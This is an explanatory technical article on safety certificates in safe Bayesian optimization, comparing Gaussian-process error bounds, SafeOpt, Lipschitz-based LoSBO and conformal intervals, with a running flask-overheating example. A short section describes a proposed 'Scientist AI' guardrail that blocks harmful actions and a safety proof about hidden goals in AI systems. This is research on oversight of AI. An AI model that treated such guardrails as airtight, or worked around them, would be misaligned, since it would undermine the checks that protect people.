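# Neural-network uncertainty estimates as safety certificates for high-dimensional experiments

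## What it means to certify an experiment as safe

A safety certificate for an experiment is a statement, made before anyone runs it, that the outcome will stay within a set limit. It comes with conditions and a probability of being wrong. Laboratories need such certificates when a computer program chooses their experiments, because a search for better results soon reaches settings that nobody has tried. The established method uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model with error bounds that are provable under stated assumptions. Gaussian processes work well with a handful of adjustable settings but poorly with molecules, protein sequences and long laboratory protocols. Neural networks handle such inputs better, and several techniques attach an uncertainty estimate to a network's prediction. Whether those estimates can replace the Gaussian process depends a good deal on what the certificate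 is meant to guarantee.

### A flask that must stay below 80 °C

Suppose a chemist feeds one reagent into another in a cooled flask. The reaction gives off heat, and the mixture begins to decompose at 80 °C, so the peak temperature must stay below that. The protocol has many settings, including feed rate, concentration, coolant temperature, stirring speed, and the order and timing of each addition. Let x be one complete choice of settings and T(x) the peak temperature it produces. T is the constraint function, the unknown quantity that must stay on the safe side of a threshold in every run. Here the threshold is 80 °C. Much of the literature uses the opposite sign. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, write the constraint as a function q(x) that is negative for unsafe choices, which for the flask is q(x)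 = 80 − T(x). The chemist wants to maximize the reaction's yield, which is a separate function of x.

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) points out that known constraints are easy to respect because one can check them before the experiment. The chemist has no formula for T and can only run a protocol and read the thermometer. A surrogate model fitted to past runs therefore has to predict T for untried protocols.

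The method also needs a starting set of choices known to be safe, which Zhang and colleagues assume is available. This set may contain a single choice; for the flask, it could be a slow, dilute addition that the chemist has run for years. The program then repeats a loop. It fits the surrogate, uses it to compute the safe set (all the protocols it currently certifies), picks a promising protocol from that set, and adds the result to the data. The surrogate's uncertainty shrinks near the new run, so neighbouring protocols may enter the safe set. This is safe Bayesian optimization, and it is stricter than ordinary constrained optimization, where only the final answer has to meet the constraint and the search may break it any number of times along the way.

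### Why a best guess is not enough

Suppose the surrogate predicts a peak temperature of 74 °C for an untried protocol. The prediction is uncertain partly because no past run used such a high feed rate. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more runs of similar protocols would reduce it. The rest of the uncertainty comes from variation between runs of the same protocol, which might peak at 73 °C one day and 75 °C the next because the room is warmer or the stirrer slips. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more runs would help estimate more precisely but would not reduce.

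*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes epistemic uncertainty as weight spread over rival theories that all fit the data. For example, two models of the reaction might explain every past run equally well, but one predicts 72 °C for the new protocol and the other predicts 95 °C because it includes a side reaction that no past run was hot enough to trigger. Ordinary training can settle on either model, since the data fit both. A certifier that had settled on the first would confidently pass the protocol, even though the chance of overheating, given the evidence, is about one half.

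Aleatoric uncertainty can come from measurement error or from real variation between runs. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) follows the usual convention of treating noise as measurement error and requiring only the underlying function value to be safe. This works if the thermometer is imprecise. But if the temperature itself varies between runs, a protocol with a typical peak of 79 °C will sometimes exceed the 80 °C limit even though its certificate is valid. The chemist then has to lower the threshold by the largest plausible deviation or certify the outcome of each run instead of the underlying value.

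The certifier therefore needs a bound on the worst plausible value. The common form is μ(x) + βσ(x), where μ(x) is the surrogate's best guess, σ(x) is its uncertainty and β is a multiplier that sets the degree of caution. A protocol enters the safe set if this upper bound is below 80 °C. With β = 2, a protocol with a best guess of 74 °C and an uncertainty of 5 °C has an upper bound of 84 °C and is rejected. If the errors follow a normal curve, it has about an 11.5% chance of overheating. A protocol with a best guess of 76 °C and an uncertainty of 1 °C has an upper bound of 78 °C and is accepted. The certifier is right to accept the protocol with the hotter prediction and reject the other, because the hotter prediction is less uncertain. If nearby runs later cut the first protocol's uncertainty from 5 °C to 2 °C without changing the best guess, its upper bound falls to 78 °C and it is accepted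 too.

A multiplier of 2 would be reasonable for one protocol the chemist had fixed in advance. But the program compares thousands of protocols in every round and picks among those with low bounds. Fiedler and colleagues therefore require bounds that hold for every input and in every round at once, with probability at least 1−δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of failure. A surrogate's variance does not provide this guarantee, because it describes the uncertainty at one point at a time.

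### Four promises under one name

Papers describe quite different guarantees as "95% safe". The table sets out four of them for a campaign of 200 runs of the flask.

| Promise | Statement | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-run | With probability at least 1−δ, no run overheats | At δ = 5%, a 5% chance that the campaign contains any overheated run |
| Rate | At most a fraction α of the runs overheat | At α = 5%, up to 10 overheated runs, however hot |
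| Expected loss | The expected loss of the next run is at most α | At α = 5%, with a loss of 1 for overheating and 0 otherwise, a 1-in-20 chance on each run |
| Coverage | The interval contains the true peak in, say, 90% of cases on average | Any number of overheated runs, if the misses fall on the protocols that the program picks |

*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) contains a whole-run guarantee that every constraint holds in every round until the algorithm stops. The theorem in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) looks similar but is much weaker, because it covers only the next experiment, with probability 1−ν. Both theorems also carry a confidence level 1−κ, a second allowance for error. If ν is 1% and failures are independent, the chance of completing 100 rounds without an unsafe experiment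 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Using per-round guarantees to ensure 95% safety over all 100 rounds, without assuming independence, would require lowering ν to 0.05%.

In the setting that Fiedler and colleagues analyse, the constraint function is fixed and only the noise is random. A 95% whole-run promise therefore means that if the chemist repeated the entire campaign many times on the same reaction, with fresh noise each time, at least 95% of the repetitions would contain no unsafe run. The figure is not the share of reactions that the method can handle, and it no longer applies if this particular reaction breaks the method's assumptions.

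Guaranteeing only a maximum violation rate removes the need for most of those assumptions. Zhang and colleagues contrast their method with SafeOpt, the best-known Gaussian-process algorithm, which is designed to avoid all violations and needs strong prior knowledge of the constraint function. Their method needs no such knowledge, but it allows violations up to a rate α, which the user can set as low as desired but not to zero. When the safety readings are free of noise, the algorithm can count violations and keep the fraction below α with certainty. When the readings are noisy, it can do so only with probability 1−δ. The chemist has to decide whether ten overheated flasks in 200 are acceptable. They probably are if overheating only spoils a batch. If it can wreck the laboratory, a guarantee about rates is of very little use, because the first violation ends the campaign.

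Expected loss accounts for degrees of harm, which can help or mislead. Suppose the loss is 0 up to 80 °C and rises linearly to 1 at 120 °C. An expected loss of 5% could then mean a peak of 82 °C on every run or a 1-in-20 chance of a runaway to 120 °C. Most chemists would not regard these as the same risk, so someone has to choose a loss function whose shape reflects that judgement.

### How a correct interval passes unsafe experiments

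The coverage promise causes the most trouble because it is the one that usually comes with a well-tested predictive model. Coverage is the probability that an interval contains the true outcome. Calibration is the broader property that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. Both are averages over many predictions. A certifier acts on a small selection of those predictions, for which the important measure is the false certification rate, the share of certified experiments that are unsafe.

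Suppose a program proposes 1,000 protocols, 900 of which would overheat. The surrogate gives each one a 95% interval for its peak temperature, and the intervals miss the true peak in exactly 50 cases, 45 of them among the overheating protocols and 5 among the safe ones. If every miss is an underestimate large enough to bring the top of the interval below 80 °C, the certifier passes 45 unsafe protocols. Suppose it also passes only 40 of the 100 safe ones, because many have intervals so wide that they extend above 80 °C. The safe set then holds 85 protocols, and 45 of them, or 53%, are unsafe, even though the intervals have 95% coverage over all 1,000 protocols.

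The result does depend on the made-up numbers. If half of the misses among the unsafe protocols were overestimates, the false certification rate would drop to 36%. If only 100 of the 1,000 protocols would overheat, and the certifier again passed 40% of the safe ones, it would pass 5 unsafe protocols and 360 safe ones, a rate of 1.4%. There is a general limit behind these figures. An unsafe protocol can enter the safe set only if its interval misses, so unsafe certified protocols make up at most 5% of all candidates. It follows that

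false certification rate ≤ 5% ÷ (share of candidates certified).

If a certifier wrongly passes at most 5% of all candidates, then at most 10% of its passes are wrong when it passes half of the candidates, but all of them could be wrong when it passes only 5%. A cautious certifier tends to pass few candidates in a large unexplored space, so a larger share of its passes could be wrong.

Something close to it occurs in real data. In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) took thousands of molecules, about 3% of them active against an HIV target, and trained a deep network to find the active ones. They then applied conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to adjust a model's outputs until they reach a required coverage. Each molecule received either the verdict "active" or no verdict. Coverage was almost exactly nominal, yet at 90% coverage about four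 in five of the molecules called "active" were inactive, and at 99% coverage more than a third were. At each level the share of molecules with no verdict was close to the nominal coverage, so at 90% only about one molecule in ten received a verdict, and the limit above is roughly 100%.

Jin and Candès work with the false discovery rate, the expected proportion of errors among the selected candidates. When candidates are selected as "safe" rather than "active", this is the expected value of the false certification rate. They also consider a blunt remedy, dividing the tolerated error by the number of candidates, which caps the chance of even one false selection. For 1,000 protocols and a 5% tolerance, each verdict would need 99.995% coverage. Conformal prediction needs at least about 20,000 held-out experiments to reach that level, more than a chemist working by hand has.

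Other datasets show the same gap, though it is usually smaller. In *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023), nominal 90% intervals for house prices covered only 61.51% of the selected cases, and correcting for the selection raised coverage to 91.43%. *Confidence on the Focal* (2024) reports overconfidence for selected drug candidates at the 90% level, although one of its two scoring methods was underconfident at a nominal level of 20%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a general limitation, which is that coverage may be far below the nominal rate for the cases that interest the user. None of these examples involves a hazard, but the same calculation applies whether cases are selected as "active" or as "safe".

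### When an AI system proposes the experiments

The question has become more pressing because AI systems now propose experiments that people or machines carry out. In a 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, a "Scientist AI" would explain data and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It would keep a probability distribution over theories and suggest experiments likely to distinguish between them. Humans would perform or simulate the experiments and return the results. Because nobody can list all possible experiments, a second network would generate candidates, some of which could be dangerous. The Scientist AI would therefore also act as a guardrail, estimating the probability that a proposed action causes harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

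*The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded, describes a later version that compares the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of releasing none, and withholds the answer if the difference is too large. The accompanying safety proof, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), covers hidden goals in the system but not honest mistakes due to a lack of data, which is normal for an untried reaction protocol.

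In protein design, a protein of only 60 amino acids has about 10^78 possible sequences, so any filter passes a tiny share of what a model could propose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, gives laboratory evidence that proteins designed by the company's general-purpose models bound to five targets. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, specialized models first filtered the candidates for designs likely to work, and a partner laboratory then tested 322 small designs, of which 35 bound. Faisal also notes that the published results include no toxicity data, so they cannot be used to train a surrogate model for toxicity.

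## How a Gaussian process certifies experiments, and what it assumes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It gives every untried protocol a best guess and an uncertainty, and each new result updates both. The kernel, a function that scores how similar two experiments are, determines how far the update spreads. To see the arithmetic, suppose that everything about the flask stays fixed except the feed rate x. Before any run, the chemist's guess for every rate is a peak of 70 °C with a standard deviation of 10 °C, and the kernel is the widely used squared exponential:

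k(x, x′) = 100 · exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

The length scale ℓ is the distance over which one result remains informative about another. With ℓ = 2 mL/min, the correlation between peaks is 0.97 at rates 0.5 mL/min apart and 0.14 at rates 4 mL/min apart.

After some runs, the updated guess and variance (the posterior mean and variance) are

μ(x) = 70 + k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ (y − 70)

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

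Here y is the list of readings, k(x) holds the kernel values between x and each past run, K holds the kernel values between all pairs of past runs, λ is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is the starting guess of 70 °C plus a weighted sum of the past readings' deviations from that guess. The variance starts at 100 and falls by an amount that depends on how well the past runs cover x. If a single run at 1 mL/min peaked at 62 °C and the thermometer is exact, the prediction at 2.5 mL/min is 64.0 °C with a standard deviation of 6.6 °C.

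The readings y appear only in the formula for the mean. The variance depends on the kernel and on where the runs were, so a reading that contradicts the model does not widen the interval unless someone refits the kernel.

### From a variance to a guarantee

A whole-run certificate needs a multiplier β large enough that, for the constraint function f,

P( |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) for all x and all rounds ) ≥ 1 − δ.

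*Towards safe Bayesian optimization with Wiener kernel regression* (Molodchyk, Teutsch and Faulwasser, 2024) restates a well-known deterministic bound for exact readings, |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ ‖f‖σ(x) at every x. In the flask, f is the deviation from 70 °C.

The quantity ‖f‖ is the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This space contains weighted sums of kernel-shaped bumps, f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a finite sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Functions that reach large values or change sharply within one length scale have large norms. In the flask, a curve that drops from 80 °C to 60 °C has a norm of at least 1.5 if the drop spans 4 mL/min, and at least 4.1 if it spans 1 mL/min.

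The proof uses the fact that, in this space, f(x) equals the inner product of f with the bump centred on x. The mean at x is a weighted sum of the values of f at past runs, so the prediction error is the inner product of f with the difference between the bump at x and the same weighted sum of bumps at the past runs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error is at most ‖f‖ times the length of that difference, and that length is σ(x). So σ(x) measures how poorly the bumps at the past runs can reproduce the bump at x.

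Noise adds a second term. For Gaussian noise, Molodchyk and colleagues list a computable version that goes back to a doctoral thesis by Yasin Abbasi-Yadkori:

β = B + √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

B is an upper bound on the RKHS norm, which the user has to supply. The square-root term accounts for the noise. The determinant inside it grows with every run, and most when the run is in a new region. The tolerated failure probability δ enters only through a logarithm, so lowering it raises β only a little. With B = 2, a noise standard deviation of 1 °C and one run, β is 5.3 at δ = 5% and 6.3 at δ = 0.1%. Moving from exact to noisy readings raises β much more, from 2 to 5.3. After the run at 1 mL/min, that increase lifts the upper bound at 2 mL/min from 72 °C to 88 °C.

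Earlier formulas were far looser. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015), which introduced SafeOpt, used a multiplier of √(2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ)), where B bounds the squared norm, t is the round and γ is the most information that t runs could give. For the flask, this multiplier is about 136 in the first round, which would put the upper bound at almost 200 °C for the rate the chemist has already tried.

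Newer work has tightened the noise term considerably. Molodchyk and colleagues separate the uncertainty due to noise from the uncertainty due to missing data, which gives narrower intervals, but their guarantee holds at only one x at a time. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee that holds for all x and all rounds, and extends it to several kinds of noise with heavier tails. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) derives a tight bound that holds with certainty when the noise has a known limit. All of this work still needs the norm bound B. Teutsch and colleagues assume that the user knows both B and the kernel, and the method in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026),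 which speeds up the computation with an approximate kernel, also needs B.

### SafeOpt, run by run

Sui and colleagues had in mind problems such as choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad setting can be painful. Their algorithm uses one function as both the reward and the constraint. The flask example fits this setup if yield rises with peak temperature, because the chemist then wants the hottest run below 80 °C. Suppose feed rates come in steps of 0.5 mL/min, readings are exact and the norm is at most 2, so β = 2. The table gives the intervals after a run at 1.0 mL/min that peaked at 62 °C, and then after a second run at 2.5 mL/min that peaked at 68 °C.

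| Feed rate (mL/min) | Interval after one run (°C) | Interval after two runs (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 62.0 (measured) | 62.0 (measured) |
| 1.5 | 57.3 to 67.2 | 61.9 to 65.4 |
| 2.0 | 53.5 to 72.3 | 64.0 to 67.5 |
| 2.5 | 50.8 to 77.1 | 68.0 (measured) |
| 3.0 | 49.2 to 81.0 | 66.8 to 73.1 |
| 3.5 | 48.6 to 84.1 | 64.4 to 78.3 |
| 4.0 | 48.5 to 86.3 | 61.4 to 83.0 |
| 5.0 | 49.1 to 88.7 | 55.7 to 88.7 |

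After the first run, the safe set contains the rates whose upper bound is below 80 °C, which are 1.0 to 2.5. SafeOpt considers two kinds of rate within this set. Possible maximizers are rates whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set. That lower bound is the measured 62 °C, so all four rates qualify. Expanders are rates where a favourable result would add a new rate to the safe set. If a run at 2.5 gave 50.8 °C, its lower bound, the upper bound at 3.0 would drop from 81 °C to about 53 °C, so 2.5 is an expander. SafeOpt next runs the maximizer or expander with the widest interval, which is 2.5.

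The reading of 68 °C brings 3.0 and 3.5 into the safe set. It also rules out 1.5 and 2.0 as maximizers, because neither can exceed 67.5 °C. The widest remaining interval is at 3.5, so the third run uses that setting. If that run peaks at 74 °C, the upper bound at 4.0 falls from 83 °C to 78 °C and the safe set grows by another step. SafeOpt keeps only the overlap between each new interval and the previous one, so bounds never loosen between rounds.

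This example certifies each rate by its own upper bound, an option that Sui and colleagues discuss. Their main version also uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how steeply the function can change. It certifies a new rate if the upper bound at some safe rate, plus L times the distance between the two rates, stays below the threshold. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) dropped the Lipschitz constant, and robotics researchers have widely adopted that variant.

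Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the main version of SafeOpt keeps every run safe and eventually finds a nearly optimal setting among those it can reach. It may never reach safe settings on the far side of an unsafe region. In a test on recorded muscle responses from rats with spinal injuries, SafeOpt explored much of the reachable set, while an ordinary optimizer soon chose unsafe settings. The kernel for that test came from 351 earlier stimulations, which a laboratory starting on a new problem would not have.

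### Why a wide interval far from the data is not enough

The squared exponential kernel is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the distance between two experiments. Far from every past run, all the entries of k(x) are close to zero, so the subtracted term in the variance vanishes and σ(x) returns to its starting value. After one run, for example, σ at 5.0 mL/min is 9.9 °C. For safety work, the most attractive property of Gaussian processes is that they become uncertain by construction where they have no data.

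But it doesn't make the certificate valid. The rate of 5.0 fails because the starting guess plus two standard deviations is 90 °C, which is above the limit. If the chemist had started from a guess of 55 °C, the same sum would be 75 °C, and the program would certify every feed rate before the first experiment. The variance returns to its starting value in both cases, so the different results come from the chemist's starting guess.

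The length scale matters just as much. With one run, the program certifies 2.5 mL/min because its upper bound is 77.1 °C. The correct upper bound is 86.3 °C if the right length scale is 1 mL/min instead of 2, and 83.6 °C if the length scale is right but the true norm is 3. An experimenter could not detect either mistake from σ.

A wrong length scale can make B too small, or leave no valid B at all. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a function from the space of one squared exponential kernel may lie outside the space of another with a different length scale, and so have no finite norm there. Practitioners usually refit the length scale as data arrive, but guarantees for that procedure are only slowly emerging.

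### What happens when β is a guess

Every SafeOpt implementation that Fiedler and colleagues knew of replaced the theoretical β with a heuristic, usually a constant. The quadrotor work used 2, and later projects used 2, 3 or 4. This is understandable because the original formula would have blocked all exploration, but it means the safety proof no longer applies.

To test the heuristic β = 2, they generated 100 one-dimensional functions from a squared exponential kernel, each with norm 10, and simulated 10,000 noisy datasets for each function. They fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each dataset and checked whether the function stayed inside μ ± 2σ everywhere. On average, the function left these bounds for 2,727 of its 10,000 datasets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, larger than the average, so the heuristic worked well for some functions and failed most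 of the time for others. A norm of 10 permits errors of up to 10σ even without noise, so setting β = 2 assumes that the function stays much closer to μ than its norm guarantees.

A violated bound does not always lead to an unsafe experiment, because the violation may occur at an input the algorithm never tries. Fiedler and colleagues therefore also ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 rounds per run. They set δ to 1% for the versions with a norm bound.

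| Version of SafeOpt | Runs that never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

With β = 2, the worst function had 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000. The average of 3.95% describes typical behaviour better, but a chemist has only one reaction and cannot know in advance whether it resembles the average or the worst case. The theorem's 1% limit applies to each function separately. In the second row, one function had a rate of 13.38%, although the average was 0.86%.

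With the correct norm bound, a million runs produced no unsafe queries, but nearly a third of the runs could not take a first step. Doubling the bound as a precaution stopped more than two thirds of them. A norm bound therefore has to be valid and fairly tight.

These tests favored the Gaussian process because the functions came from the same kernel that the model used. In a further test with the Matérn kernel, another common choice, Fiedler and colleagues set the length scale to four times its correct value, and some queries were unsafe even though β followed the theorem. Using a squared exponential kernel for Matérn functions made little difference to performance as long as the length scale was right.

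### Where a norm bound could come from

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) concludes that nobody can currently derive a reliable norm bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. A chemist may know the heat of reaction and the capacity of the cooling jacket, but no known method turns those facts into an RKHS norm. This problem doesn't arise in simulations, because the researcher has the true function. Molodchyk and colleagues, for example, obtained their bound of 3 by fitting kernels to the function that their algorithm was supposed to discover.

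Past runs can give only a lower limit on the norm, even if their readings are exact, because a function can pass through every reading and still have a sharp spike between two of them. The three flask runs at 1.0, 2.5 and 3.5 mL/min show that the norm is at least 1.3. More runs could show that it exceeds 2, but no finite number of runs could rule that out.

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) try to estimate an upper bound on the norm anyway, as does the earlier algorithm *PACSBO* (2024). They simulate many random functions that agree with the data up to noise, rank them by norm and take a value near the top. With enough simulated functions, this value exceeds the true norm with high probability, provided that the true norm behaves like another draw from the same distribution. Simulating more functions is easy and improves the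 statistics, but it provides no evidence that this condition holds. The simulated norms also depend on the range from which the user draws the random coefficients, so a guess about that range partly replaces the guess about the norm. The method performed well in robot simulations and on a real inverted pendulum, and it is surely better than picking a norm at random. For a new chemical reaction, however, I would not call its output a proof of safety without a separate reason to believe that the condition holds.

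### Resting safety on a slope instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose to take the safety decision away from the Gaussian process. Their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), needs a limit L on how fast the constraint function can change and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After a run at rate x with reading y, it certifies every rate x′ for which

y + E + L·|x − x′| ≤ 80 °C.

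The proof is that the true peak at x is at most y + E, and moving to x′ can add at most L times the distance between them. If L and E are correct, every run is certain to be safe, whatever the kernel, length scale or β. The Gaussian process still chooses which certified protocol to try next, so a bad model wastes experiments without making them dangerous.

Suppose L is 8 °C per mL/min and E is 1 °C. The run at 2.5 mL/min that peaked at 68 °C leaves 11 °C of room, which certifies rates up to 3.875 mL/min, or 3.5 on the half-step grid. If L is 12 instead, the grid limit falls to 3.0. In the simulations, LoSBO made no unsafe queries, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached a final performance of 90.90%, better than any version in the table. There is no proof that LoSBO will eventually find the best reachable setting, although Fiedler and colleagues did not see it fail to do so in their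 tests.

A slope bound L is easier to discuss than an RKHS norm because it has units that a chemist understands. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving it from physics or a detailed simulation, but whether anyone can know it depends on the system. Near thermal runaway, a small increase in feed rate can raise the peak temperature by tens of degrees, so a bound that holds under gentle conditions may be too low where the safety limit matters. Estimating L from experiments is circular, because those experiments must already be safe. The simulations computed L from the true function and added 10%, so their perfect safety record confirms the proof but is little evidence of how often a practitioner's L would be right.

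The noise limit also needs justification. A thermometer may have a specified maximum error, but Gaussian noise has no maximum. Even with a correct limit, a protocol that truly peaks at 79.5 °C may give a reading above 80 °C and cause a false alarm. Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the noise limit in their experiments to prevent this, which slowed expansion. With several settings, the user also needs a sensible measure of distance between protocols, which is hard to define when the settings include the order of additions or the structure of a molecule.

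### What a neural surrogate should be compared with

A neural uncertainty estimate without a proof lacks the guarantee that the theorem gives for a Gaussian process, but that guarantee requires a kernel, a length scale and a norm bound that a laboratory rarely has for a new reaction. The laboratory would probably use a Gaussian process with a fitted length scale and β set to 2 or 3. This is also a heuristic, so its failure rate needs to be measured, just as a network's does.

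A useful test would therefore include the Gaussian process with both the theoretical β and the usual constant, β = 2, and give every method the same prior information. Giving the Gaussian process the true norm from a simulation, or drawing all the test functions from its own kernel, would give it an unfair advantage. The test should report results for the worst function as well as the average, and count runs that never start as well as unsafe ones, since a method can avoid every accident by not exploring. A method that beat β = 2 could reasonably replace it as a heuristic, but this would not justify guaranteeing safety for a whole run of an experiment that could wreck the laboratory, because β = 2 was unsafe in about 4% of runs under favourable conditions.

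## Keeping the Gaussian process for molecules, sequences and long protocols

The flask example has so far varied one setting. A real protocol may have fifty, and a molecule or protein is a structure rather than a list of settings. With newer kernels and fitting methods, Gaussian processes predict well in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so their reputation for failing on such inputs is partly out of date, but guaranteeing safety there is much harder.

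### What breaks as the number of settings grows

Rescale each setting to run from 0 to 1, so that the possible protocols fill a unit cube. Suppose a safe run at the centre leaves 10 °C of room, and the peak temperature rises by at most 40 °C per unit of distance. A slope-based certificate like LoSBO's then covers a ball of radius 0.25 around that run. With d settings, the ball fills this share of the cube:

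π^(d/2) · 0.25^d / Γ(d/2 + 1)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The table also gives the typical distance between two random protocols, √(d/6), and the correlation between their peak temperatures under a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of 0.5.

| Settings | Share certified by one run | Typical distance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.196 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
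| 10 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.29 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴³ | 2.89 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

One safe run certifies a fifth of all protocols when there are two settings, but with ten, covering the cube would take at least 411,000 runs. The Gaussian process also struggles with ten settings, because almost every untried protocol is nearly uncorrelated with every past run. Its σ for those protocols stays at the starting value, so with the chemist's cautious starting guess the program certifies almost nothing.

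Sequences are no better. A 32-step protocol with 32 possible operations at each step has 32³² versions, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸. Even if one safe result certified every version that differs from the tested one in at most two steps, it would cover only 477,649 versions, or about 3 × 10⁻⁴³ of the total.

SafeOpt also has to check a list of candidates, and ten values for each of ten settings make ten billion candidates. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) reports that this makes the algorithm difficult to apply beyond three dimensions. Fiedler and colleagues offer a variant of LoSBO for moderately high dimensions that avoids the list, but it does not enlarge the small certified ball around each run.

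Computing a Gaussian process's posterior requires inverting the kernel matrix K, which has one row and one column per run, so the computing time grows with the cube of the number of runs. Ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, put the practical limit at roughly 1,000 to 2,000 data points. That is enough for a chemist with 200 runs but far too few for a laboratory that screens 100,000 molecules.

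For molecules, the distance between two inputs is a poor guide to how similarly they behave. The usual way to turn a protein into numbers is one-hot encoding, which gives each position 20 entries, one of them 1 and the rest 0. The squared Euclidean distance between two proteins of equal length is then twice the number of positions where they differ. Replacing an amino acid with a chemically similar one therefore counts as much as replacing it with one that unfolds the protein. Inserting a single amino acid at the start shifts every later position, so two almost identical proteins end up far apart. With a kernel built on this distance, a Gaussian process extends evidence of safety from one protein to others that behave differently.

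### Longer length scales

The simplest repair is to increase the length scale in proportion to √d, which keeps the correlation between random protocols at 0.51 however many settings there are. *Scalable neural network-based blackbox optimization* (2025) notes that researchers had long considered standard Bayesian optimization ineffective in high dimensions, but that it can perform well when the prior for the length scale grows with the dimension. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) attributes some of the poor results to the fitting procedure. If fitting starts from a short length scale, the gradient that should correct it is practically zero, so the length scale never changes.

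*BO4Mob* (2025), a set of traffic-planning benchmarks, summarizes recent studies in which standard methods remained competitive in thousands of dimensions. In *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization*, Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) used a simpler model, a Gaussian process with a linear kernel. After a geometric transformation of the inputs, it matched the best existing methods on tasks with 60 to 6,000 dimensions, including molecular tasks with more than 20,000 observations. *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) reports gains from isotropic models, which use one length scale for all settings.

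These results are about optimization, where a bad prediction wastes one experiment. In a safety certificate, a longer length scale assumes that the temperature changes more slowly as the settings change. If the radius is 0.25 with two settings, the same √d rule stretches it to 1.25 with 50. The certified share then rises from about 10⁻⁴³ to as much as 10⁻⁸ without any new data, because the assumed slope has dropped from 40 °C to 8 °C per unit. The certificate is wrong if the temperature still rises steeply with even one of the 50 settings.

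In a small demonstration in their 2022 work on accelerators, Kirschner and colleagues fitted the same function with length scales of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. With the longest, the model's estimate of the safe region was wrong after the first measurement, and the method then selected an unsafe point. Linear kernels are riskier still. With exact readings, 51 well-placed runs determine a linear function of 50 settings, so σ falls to zero everywhere, including regions where the real reaction runs away.

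### Searching along lines

LineBO, the algorithm in Kirschner and colleagues' 2019 paper, keeps the full Gaussian process but searches one line at a time. Each line passes through the best protocol found so far and runs in a random direction, along one setting, or along an estimated direction of improvement. LineBO runs SafeOpt on that line, moves to the best point found, and draws another line. A few hundred points can represent a line, so the list of candidates stays short.

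The safety guarantee carries over unchanged, since a bound that holds at every protocol also holds on every line. It still needs the right kernel and a valid norm bound for the function of all the settings. The algorithm can't reach some safe protocols that SafeOpt can, because it only moves in straight lines through safe territory. Kirschner and colleagues note that it can fail on a U-shaped safe region even with two settings. Their convergence proof for random directions, which ignores the safety constraint, also shows how slow a global search can be. Halving the bound on the remaining error takes about 23 times as many lines if the function varies in 10 directions, and about 740,000 times as many if it varies in 40. Progress is much faster near a good solution.

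The experiments tuned up to 40 parameters of the Swiss Free Electron Laser, though only one run tuned all 40. The safe version of the algorithm kept the laser's pulse energy above a required minimum. The monitors that detect damaging electron losses were not usable at the time, so this was a fairly mild test of safety.

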